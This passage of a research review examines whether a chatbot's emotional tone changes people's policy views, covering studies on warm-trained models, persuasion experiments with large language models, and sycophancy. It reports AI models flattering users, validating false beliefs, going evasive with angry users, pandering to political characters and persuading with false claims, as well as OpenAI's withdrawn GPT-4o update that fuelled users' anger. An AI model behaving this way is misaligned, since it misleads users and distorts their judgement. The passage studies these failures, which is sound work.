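| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Some of the errors look like misplaced courtesy. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes a question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The warm version of Mistral-Small answered with an apology for an earlier mix-up, the phrase "You're absolutely right", and the wrong name, John Swinney. Alex Salmond resigned, and Swinney succeeded him.

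Because extra training can damage a model whatever style it teaches, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold version of the same replies, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to cause errors, though fewer and less consistently. The warm-trained models did about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and of refusing harmful requests, and only the smallest did worse on general knowledge, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen little wrong.

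Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth makes models less reliable. They argue that warm models should be compared with models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. When they trained three small models on the original replies, reliability often fell at least as much as it did with warm replies. A Llama model lost 9 points on common misconceptions either way, and a DeepSeek model lost 14 points on trivia after neutral training but only 5 after warm training. They attribute this to training on long chats, which prepares models poorly for short factual questions.

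The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and nearly ten times as many conversations as the other study, and small models are probably easier to damage. Their results also suggest that warmth does some of the harm. When they used training data that resembled the test questions, warm replies lowered all three models' scores on an honesty test by 9 to 23 points. Replies with a tone suited to each task did less harm to two of the models and raised the third's score by 20 points. Warm training probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but at least in small models, a good part of the damage comes from the training itself.

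It is unclear how far this applies to current models. Ibrahim and colleagues tested Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, all of which date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a leading model of 2026. The closest work is a benchmark that Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) present in *FIGS*. It covers eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user puts pressure on each model over several messages, and a judge scores sycophancy separately from how well the replies acknowledge the user's feelings. The models tended to give in, and telling them to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but colder. The tension between warmth and accuracy therefore persists in newer models, but the benchmark exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use because it favours scenarios in which another model had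 already failed.

Giving a model a personality has less predictable effects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. But most of the models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one.

None of these experiments measured anyone's policy views, but the errors could affect them. If the tenant writes that she is miserable and has read that rent caps always lead to more building, a warm model is more likely to agree with her, and she may support the cap more strongly because of a false claim. This is the information route, even though it began with a decision about tone. A developer deciding whether to make a model warmer should count the whole effect, since the decision causes all of it. But the experiments don't show what would happen if an editor made one answer warmer and kept its claims the same.

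The training also went beyond wording. According to the instructions reproduced in the 2025 preprint, the warm rewrites were meant to reassure users and validate their feelings, and a model that learns to do this may easily start validating their beliefs as well.

### The advantage of seeming neutral

A calm answer may persuade partly because it looks impartial. The closest evidence comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to change the person's mind while remaining truthful.

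Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Another group read about biases with no political direction, and a control group read nothing.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group but only 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16–40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warned group stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more than the control group. Both warnings about the opposing party reduced persuasion significantly more than the message about undirected bias did, so people seem to have reacted to which side the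 model favored, and not just to hearing that it was imperfect.

Applying this result to tone is an inference, because DiGiuseppe and Robison told people about the model's politics and did not vary how it wrote. If a calm tone makes a chatbot seem neutral, and seeming neutral makes people less defensive, then calm answers should persuade better. The experiment supports only the second premise. The first is plausible, since an answer that calls the rent cap "wretched" sounds partisan, but a reader who already dislikes the cap might hear it as candour. People's views still moved by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, so seeming neutral probably accounts for less than half of the chatbot's influence, unless many people didn't believe the warning.

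The argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that anger persuades. An indignant answer against the cap should win over fewer people than a calm one if indignation makes a chatbot look biased, but it might win over more if anger makes people want to restrain whoever they blame. Counting both outcomes as evidence that tone matters would make the claim almost impossible to disprove. A more useful prediction would be that indignation strengthens the views of people who already lean towards the chatbot's position and puts off everyone else. The average effect could then hide both changes, as it could have in Banks and Valentino's experiment.

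In an experiment reported in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, GPT-5.1 disagreed with people either combatively, with openings such as "No offense, but...", or collaboratively. People who argued for their own side moved towards the chatbot's position in both cases, and the style made little difference. But the experiment split 469 people across eight versions of the conversation, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

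### Direct tests of emotional appeals

A few researchers have told chatbots to persuade people with emotion. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, had a GPT-3.5 chatbot argue for a legal market in kidneys. The 632 Americans in the main analysis either wrote down their own views or talked to a chatbot that used one of four styles:

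- utilitarian arguments, about the overall good
- deontological arguments, about rights and duties
- emotional appeals
- a story about someone who needed a transplant.

All four styles made people more favourable to the market straight afterwards. The emotional appeals shifted attitudes by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for the deontological arguments and 0.47 for the utilitarian ones. These are standard deviations of people's changes in attitude, so they aren't directly comparable with most other effects on policy views. A week later, the emotional effect was 0.17 and no longer statistically significant, while the effects of the other three styles were still significant.

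The data don't show that emotional persuasion fades faster than other kinds. After seven weeks, the emotional effect was 0.18, the utilitarian effect 0.19 and the story's effect 0.22. Only the story's effect was statistically significant, and only barely. With fewer than 100 people in each group, differences this small can't be distinguished from chance. Sheen found no significant difference between the two rational styles together and the two intuitive ones, emotion and story. By the seventh week, people who had talked to any of the chatbots had not changed their views significantly more than people who had only written theirs down.

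The test has other limits. It used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and few people have firm opinions about kidney markets. Sheen also studied free trade, using GPT-4o, but that experiment compared appeals to people's own party with appeals to the opposing one and did not test emotional appeals. The emotional chatbot in the kidney study asked people to imagine waiting for a transplant that might never come, while the utilitarian one discussed the supply of organs and the seller's freedom to choose. Tone and content therefore changed together. Sheen asked people whether the chatbot had used emotion but not whether they had felt any.

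*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* comes closer to measuring feelings. One of its prompts told recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid images and talk of injustice while promoting real British petitions, such as one to end the two-child limit on benefits. Afterwards, people rated how strongly they had experienced the effect each prompt was meant to have, and the prompts broadly worked as intended. Every strategy in the experiment, including the emotional one, raised the share of people who signed by at least 16 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation.

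This is good evidence that an emotional chatbot can get people to act, but weaker evidence that it can change their policy preferences, because the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. The emotional prompt also changed what the models said, and the analysis did not test whether people signed because of what they felt.

### Voice

Speech conveys arousal better than text does, so tone might matter more when chatbots talk. *The sound of persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to change the political views of about 4,300 people in live phone conversations. Every agent had the same prompt and a randomly assigned male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The results showed no meaningful difference in persuasion between the two.

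This is only slight evidence against the view, because a voice's apparent gender isn't its emotional tone. The method is more useful than the result. A speech program could read the same rent-control answer to some people in a calm voice and to others in an indignant one, whereas changing the tone of a typed answer requires changing its words. The cleanest experiment would use a single spoken answer, because in a live call the words would start to differ once people replied differently.

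Businesses already experiment with the emotional tone of automated calls. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) ran five randomized field experiments with 123,946 calls. They argue that companies should match a voice's features, including its emotional tone, to the social context of a call instead of looking for one voice that works best everywhere. If they are right, a tone that suits a conversation about rents might fail in one about terrorism. But these were commercial calls, and deciding whether to accept an offer is different from reconsidering a policy.

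### The missing link

The case for this view still lacks an experiment in which a chatbot's tone changes people's feelings and those feelings then change a policy preference. The charity-bot study measured people's feelings but not their policy views, and the kidney study did the reverse.

Part of the difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

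***n* = 16 / *d*²**

people in each group, where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, 0.1 requires 1,600 and 0.05 requires 6,400. The kidney study started with about 120 people per group, enough to detect reliably only a difference of about 0.37 between two styles. If rewording an answer has an effect of 0.05, most existing experiments would have missed it.

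Even a very large experiment would leave open whether the feeling caused the change of view. Researchers could test this by telling half the readers in advance that the wording might make them angry. If people were treating their anger as a sign of how bad the rent cap is, the notice should weaken the effect, as mentioning the weather did in Schwarz and Clore's telephone study. But the notice might also weaken the effect by making readers distrust the answer. Researchers would therefore also need to measure trust and give the same notice to some of the people who read the calm version.

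## The view that information, not emotion, does the persuading

The researchers who ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion explain their results with little reference to emotion. They say a chatbot changes policy views by supplying claims and arguments, and persuades more when it makes more claims in a conversation. David Rand, a senior author of two of these studies, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that language models move attitudes "by providing many factual claims that support their side". If models persuade only in this way, the calm and indignant answers about the rent cap should affect the tenant about equally, because both make the same three claims, and an unemotional answer that made 20 claims should move her more than either.

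This view predates chatbots. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues from a large set of survey experiments that people of different politics mostly move slightly towards new information, and by similar amounts. He finds that they rarely dig in when facts count against their side, as political scientists had long suspected they did. If he is right, it should also be unusual for a message to push people in opposite directions, as the anger task seemed to do in Banks and Valentino's experiment. A chatbot would also have a clear advantage over a canvasser because it can draw on more facts about a subject such as rents.

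### Eight ways to argue

The main evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and drew 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and randomly gave it one of eight prompts. They then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in the transcripts. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

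| What the prompt asked for | Effect compared with the basic prompt, all experiments (points) | The same, latest experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, latest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate: devices from parliamentary speeches | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms: showing that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
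| Basic: just be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling: personal experiences and narratives | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeals to the listener's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: drawing out the listener's views first | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The basic prompt shifted people's attitudes by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, and the information prompt shifted them by 10.60. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change.

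Storytelling is the closest of the eight to an emotional appeal, and its average result is very close to zero. The standard error was 0.23, so the data are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 0.4 points over the basic prompt. But a good story can be calm, and none of the prompts was designed mainly to stir a particular feeling. The researchers also caution that the worse results for the psychological strategies apply only to the way these models carried them out. Deep canvassing depends on a person feeling listened to, and people may not feel that way with a machine.

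The experiments also tested whether a model persuades better when it has information about the user. Some models got the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some also got details such as age, party and ideology. This information increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. The increase should have been larger if different people needed very different approaches. However, the models were not told to use the details to adjust their tone, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that a chatbot could find the right tone for each user.

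*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested the effect of restricting a model's use of facts. In experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, models argued for one of the two leading candidates. They relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, and a model instructed not to use facts persuaded much less. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters varied the model's use of facts. However, a model that can't cite facts has to fill its replies with something else, so the restricted version probably sounded different as well as giving less information. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of information, just as comparing emotional prompts doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

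The evidence from a smaller study is less clear. In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared a generic AI-written message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive conversations. All of them changed attitudes, but the tailored messages and conversations did little better than the generic message. This suggests that rapport and personal fit add little. The result is also hard to reconcile with the information view, because a conversation has room for more claims than a single message. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single message in the much larger *Science* experiments, so the smaller study may have missed the difference.

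### Slowing the AI down

If a chatbot persuades by supplying many claims quickly, it should lose its advantage when it has to write like a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments, comprising 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three, the conversations covered ten British policy questions, and the AI used the information prompt.

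The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and earned more if they persuaded more. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points, and the AI moved people by 5.9 points more. The AI still had a lead months later, though a much smaller one.

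The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to match them, with replies of about 55 words that arrived after about 92 seconds. The number of claims it made fell from roughly 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It was then about as persuasive as the debaters, who had by then spent two four-hour sessions studying how the AI had beaten them (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

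People also rated their partner after each conversation, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Rating | Change when the AI had to write short, slow replies |
|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | about −11.8 |
| How much the person learned | about −11.8 |
| How far the person felt understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restriction mainly removed information, not warmth or rapport. The ratings tend to support this, but people also felt noticeably less understood, and cutting a reply from 294 words to 55 leaves less room for sympathy as well as for facts. If feeling understood makes people easier to persuade, its decline may explain some of the lost 4.2 points.

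The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims per conversation, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average persuasive effects (R² = 0.89). On such a scale, going from 4 claims to 12 counts for as much as going from 12 to 36. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a statistically significant difference between the AI and the humans.

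Claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (an R² of 0.75). People could barely tell when a partner was making things up, as the correlation between the share of claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05. In the *Science* experiments, telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information made somewhat more of its claims inaccurate but did not make it more persuasive. In the same experiments, one version of GPT-4o was accurate in 78% of its claims under other prompts but only 62% under the information prompt. So "information" here means specific claims, some of which are wrong.

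In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations persuaded no better than the fact-led ones and trailed the AI by 6.0 points. The humans chose their own approach, so they may have picked the one they were best at, and random assignment might have produced a different result. Still, the result does not support the idea that humans lost to the AI because they argued too drily.

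### Changing the manner and keeping the substance

All of these experiments vary the content of a model's responses. The closest to a clean test of tone is an experiment on personal conflicts by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). They asked 804 Americans to imagine themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

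Everyone then read one reply from an AI. It either took the person's side or agreed with the forum, and it was either warm, informal and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Chance decided both features separately, which gives four versions:

| | Warm style | Neutral style |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the person's side** | Friendly approval | Plain approval |
| **Agrees with the forum** | Friendly criticism | Plain criticism |

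This design let the researchers estimate the effect of style among people who got the same verdict. People who read approval rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right, an increase of about 62%, and 1.34 points less willing to apologise or make amends, a decrease of about 28%. Style had no significant effect on either judgement and did not change the effect of approval. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style of sycophantic replies is unlikely to fix the problem.

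Style could have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect, but it mattered far less than substance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of approval on feeling in the right was 1.75 to 2.39, a margin of 0.32 either way. If the four groups were about equal in size, the estimate for style should be about as precise, and the experiment would probably have detected an effect of around half a point, roughly a quarter of the effect of approval.

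The result is harder to apply to policy. Participants were judging themselves, not a proposal, and people care about being a good friend differently from how they care about rent control. The experiment also varied warmth, which is only one kind of tone. A warm reply is unlikely to make anyone want to punish a landlord, the sort of effect anger has in the experiments on induced emotion. Approval isn't purely information either, since a reply that takes someone's side can comfort them as well as give them reasons.

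*Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023) reports an earlier experiment that did measure policy views. Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control and let them argue online. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested rewordings of one person's messages before they were sent. The suggestions were more polite, acknowledged the other side's view, or restated what the other person had written, and the writer could use one or ignore them all. The rewording improved people's ratings of the conversations and made people more respectful of their opponents' right to disagree, but it did not change their views on gun policy.

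An AI changed the tone of a political argument while leaving its substance much the same, and people's policy preferences did not shift. This is some of the better evidence for the information view, but the conversation was between two people, and the AI served only as an editor. The argument also changed few minds otherwise, and politeness might increase the effect only of a strong case.

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined how emphatic a persuader sounds. Earlier research had attributed part of a language model's persuasive advantage over humans to maximizers, words such as "completely" and "absolutely". In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, though it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. An emphatic tone therefore doesn't explain why the AI was more persuasive than people, although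 it could still affect how persuasive a given answer is.

### What the number of claims leaves unexplained

Some figures in the same studies don't fit the claim-counting account well. In the latest of the *Science* experiments, the free choice, debate and norms prompts led models to make almost the same number of claims, between 12.0 and 12.8 per conversation. Yet free choice was 1.87 points more persuasive than the basic prompt, debate was 1.16 points more persuasive, and norms was 0.91 points less persuasive. The 2.8-point gap between free choice and norms is as large as the information prompt's advantage over the basic one. If each claim added 0.30 points, the extra claims under the norms prompt should have made it about 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic prompt.

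The kind of claim may explain this. The norms prompt told models to show that other people agreed, and a list of polling figures is weak evidence of whether a rent cap works. If this explanation is right, information could still do the persuading, but more claims would not always mean more persuasion. Tone may also have differed between these prompts, which the claim counts don't measure.

Deep canvassing raises a different problem for this view. Across the experiments, models using it made only about one to two and a half claims per conversation, yet they moved people by roughly 6.8 points, nearly two-thirds as much as models using the information prompt. Most of a chatbot's effect on attitudes thus seems to occur even when it makes hardly any checkable claims. But an argument can give a reason without making a checkable claim, as in "Nobody should have to leave the street they grew up on",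 said in support of a rent cap. Anyone who counts such reasons as information can still credit the whole effect to information. However, that sentence also carries some feeling, and the number of checkable claims doesn't show whether the reason or the feeling persuaded people.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidates at each turn. Applied to two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The researchers do not make this rough calculation, and a claim may have more effect in a conversation that contains few of them. Even so, something else about the chosen replies probably mattered, perhaps better arguments, a clearer structure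 or a more suitable tone.

The debaters are another exception. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise that implies a new average of roughly 4.6. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the debaters evidently persuaded more with each claim. They may have picked better claims, timed them better or sounded more convincing. In a typed conversation, sounding more convincing is close to tone in the sense used here.

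None of this overturns the link between claims and persuasion, which appears among humans as well as AI models, but it does make an R² of 0.89 less impressive than it looks. The figure describes 13 group averages, and the groups differed in many ways besides how many claims they made. It doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why any one person changed her mind.

This view is hard to establish for the same reason that the emotional route is. Random assignment of the prompt shows that the prompt changes the number of claims, but not that the claims change people's views, because the prompt may also have changed other things. A model instructed to cite evidence probably also sounds more sober and expert than one instructed to tell stories. If sounding expert persuades people, the analysis will attribute that effect to the claims.

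Hackenburg and colleagues themselves offer three possible reasons why the number of claims might matter:

- Each claim could add a little persuasion.
- A longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person.
- People could take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

If claims persuade by making the AI seem knowledgeable, their effect is partly a matter of style. The reader is responding to an impression of competence, much as she might respond to a calm tone. The finding that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones fits this possibility, but it also fits the simpler one that people believed the false claims.

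The *Science* experiments compared persuasion with how much people thought they had learned, and participants in the later policy conversations rated their partner. Neither analysis linked attitude change to how angry, worried or hopeful people felt about the issue. Emotion could therefore have contributed to persuasion alongside the claims in every condition without these analyses detecting it. They do show that instructing a model to supply facts increases persuasion more reliably than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to values.

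The studies also provide less confirmation than the same number of independent studies would, because several share authors and a recruitment platform. Kobi Hackenburg is the lead or joint lead author of the *Science* experiments, the contest with human experts and the experiments on petitions, and all three recruited British participants through the same online platform. Rand is a senior author of both the *Science* experiments and the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. The samples are large and most of the main comparisons were planned in advance, so there is no particular reason to doubt the results. But an outside team might try harder to make the emotional and psychological prompts persuasive.

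### Changing minds and getting people to act

The information view is weakest when the outcome is an action. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that information-dense conversations are less effective at moving people to real political action, citing *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. That paper's two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. In the first, models that argued from information about the issue raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 under a mixture of other prompts. But the share of people who signed rose by almost the same amount under both approaches, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

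The second experiment compared eight strategies. The information prompt raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The emotional prompt raised it by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it was more effective than the information prompt, but by less than 4.4 points. Other techniques that have little to do with tone were more effective than either.

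Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, people's sense of having learned something also correlated at 0.87 with the change in attitudes but at −0.15 with the change in signing. The effects on attitudes and on signing were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These two figures are only weak evidence that the effects are unrelated. The 0.18 comes from just eight strategies, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed so little in their effect on signing that any relationship would be hard to detect.

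A plausible explanation is that information changed the attitudes of people who did not yet support a petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who already agrees that the state should support disabled children needs a reason to sign now rather than another statistic about them.

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each try to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had chatted about something unrelated, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so at first sight this result also seems to support the view that information does the persuading.

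But people also rated how far their partner had done seven things that might encourage giving, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on every one, including emotional activation. The largest gaps were for helping people to form a definite plan (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and drawing them into a commitment (12.6). The AI's lead on all seven may mean that some people just gave high marks to a partner who had convinced them. The facts themselves may also have stirred emotion, since learning what a pound buys for a hungry child can move people even without emotional language.

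A claim can persuade a reader because she believes it, because it upsets her, or both. A model told to stick to facts can still select upsetting ones, so it is misleading to treat information and emotion as competing explanations for persuasion.

Arousing emotion doesn't always get people to act either. In a 2026 trial, letters that an AI wrote as if from the future raised people's emotions but did not lead them to act. With the petition prompt, the model could ask for a specific step and offer it at once, which a letter may not be able to do. If the tenant already opposes the rent cap, an indignant answer that ends with the date of the council meeting might do more to get her to attend than to change her opinion, and the date could well matter more than the indignation.

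## The view that the danger lies in siding with the user's anger

A chatbot can affect politics by strengthening views people already hold. Suppose the tenant already supports the rent cap. She has just lost her fifth flat to a higher bidder, and she tells a chatbot that landlords are parasites and the council should cap every rent in the city tomorrow. The chatbot agrees, describes a few more greedy landlords and tells her she has every right to be furious. She may come away surer that she is right, keener on a harsh cap and less patient with anyone who has doubts. An experiment that counted only people who switched sides would miss these changes.

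People who hold this view worry more about sycophancy than about persuasion. They think the tone that matters most is often the user's own, because a model may match it and supply reasons for it. The danger is serious only if models side with angry users and their support hardens those users' views. Models do tend to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It is less clear that anger increases this tendency.

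### OpenAI's withdrawn update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's short notice about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and did not mention anger. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the model had tried to please people by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

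OpenAI mentioned anger nowhere else in that account. It gave no example, did not estimate how often the model had fuelled anger and did not mention politics. The incident shows that a leading developer thought its model had made users angrier, but it does not show whether their views on any policy changed.

For this update, OpenAI added a training score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse.

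OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its other checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

Training on users' ratings could produce a model that sides with anger, because the tenant would probably rate an answer that shares her fury above one that asks whether the landlord's costs have gone up. This is a guess, since OpenAI's account does not break the ratings down by the user's mood. The company's later test for political bias does count amplifying a user's charged language as a fault.

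### Telling a model that the user is angry

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Jiayi Li and colleagues measured how a user's mood changes the verdicts a model gives. They used 200 posts about personal conflicts and 400 from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, and put each post to seven models in several ways:

1. The model commented on the post as something a stranger had written. Li and colleagues did this with five neutral wordings of the request and took the majority verdict as the model's independent judgement.
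2. The model received the same post as a message from the user, with no request attached.
3. The model received it from the user again, with a note in its background instructions that the user had been feeling angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic.

GPT-4.1 then labelled each reply to an opinion as agreeing, partly agreeing, disagreeing or taking no stance. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators fairly well (a kappa of about 0.77, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

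The models were less critical of the user than of the stranger even when they had no information about mood. When they had judged a stranger's behaviour to be wrong, they withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. On opinions, Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 13.2%. The models may have been less critical of the user partly because only the stranger's version asked for an assessment.

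That objection doesn't apply to the results on mood, which compare one message from the user with another. GPT-4o moved from disagreement to no stance 63.2 percentage points more often with the note about anger than without a note. For distress, the increase was 57.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved to no stance more often, by 22.0 to 44.9 points under nearly all the emotions, while Claude barely changed.

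This is evasive sycophancy, in which a model avoids disagreeing by taking no stance. Cheerful moods tended to move the models from partial to full agreement with the user, while negative moods generally made that shift less likely. With an angry user, then, the models usually became more evasive rather than more supportive of the user's view.

The 63.2-point figure also rests on very few posts. GPT-4o, judging independently, disagreed in only 9.6% of the 400 cases, or about 38 posts, so the figure corresponds to 24 of them. The margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. The effect is still large, but it is not clearly specific to anger, because the results for anger and distress differ by only two posts.

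It also matters that the models learned of the anger from a line in the instructions, while the wording of the post stayed the same. Nothing connected the anger to the opinion, so the user could have been angry about something unrelated. When Li and colleagues had the user mention the feeling in an earlier message instead, the pattern was much the same, except that Claude became noticeably more lenient about personal conflicts, by 16.0 points when the user was distressed.

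The evasive replies followed recognizable patterns. When a user complained of hypocrisy between political groups and pointed to hostile comments online, models responded that social media often amplifies conflict but did not address the hypocrisy. Gemini tended to restate the user's opinion and add that the issue was complex. DeepSeek called the user's feelings valid, and GPT-5 asked questions that changed the subject.

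Tone and stance were connected in these replies. All seven models wrote more sympathetically under each of the seven moods, and replies that took no stance were the most sympathetic. Their emotional content also matched the user's least, which suggests that the sympathy was rather generic. Replies that disagreed were still fairly sympathetic, so the models could sound kind without giving up their criticism.

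GPT-4o pushed back more often when it had no information about the user's mood. It is reasonable to want chatbots to stay neutral on contested policies, but that doesn't justify the difference, because the opinions that models disagreed with often contained misinformation or something else they treated as a problem. Whether losing that pushback changes anyone's policy views is unknown, because Li and colleagues studied only the models' replies. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

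### When the anger is in the user's wording

Real users swear, exaggerate and accuse, and rarely announce their mood in a separate note. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *AI Pandering* by having one model play an opinionated user and argue with ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok. The model played five political characters, from the far left to the far right, in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Each character had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. The confrontational ones were sarcastic and impatient and could express moral outrage.

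The chatbots moved towards endorsing the character's opening view in 60–90% of conversations, and *AI Pandering* reports that they pandered most to extreme and confrontational characters. But the simulated user ended each conversation with a code word showing whether it thought the chatbot had come to agree with it, and by that measure the confrontational characters appear to have won agreement less often than the sympathetic ones. This may be because the confrontational characters were told to assume that many opponents argue in bad faith, which would make them slow to accept that anyone agreed with them. A chatbot could also pander in ways the code word doesn't capture, such as sounding less certain of a fact.

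ChatGPT told practically every character, however cranky, that vaccines do not do more harm than good. But the chatbots hedged more with conservative characters when asked whether illegal immigrants vote. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that models adjust their answers to the user where they can add qualifications without stating an outright falsehood. Most policy questions leave plenty of room for that. The chatbots also encouraged some form of action, at least implicitly, in 95–99% of conversations with the most extreme characters.

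The confrontational simulated users differed from the others in how they argued as well as in their anger. The experiments on warm-trained models changed less of the message, and in those, a user's sadness led to extra errors while anger had no clear effect. Models do seem to accommodate people with strong political views, but there is little evidence that anger itself makes them do so.

### What agreement does to people

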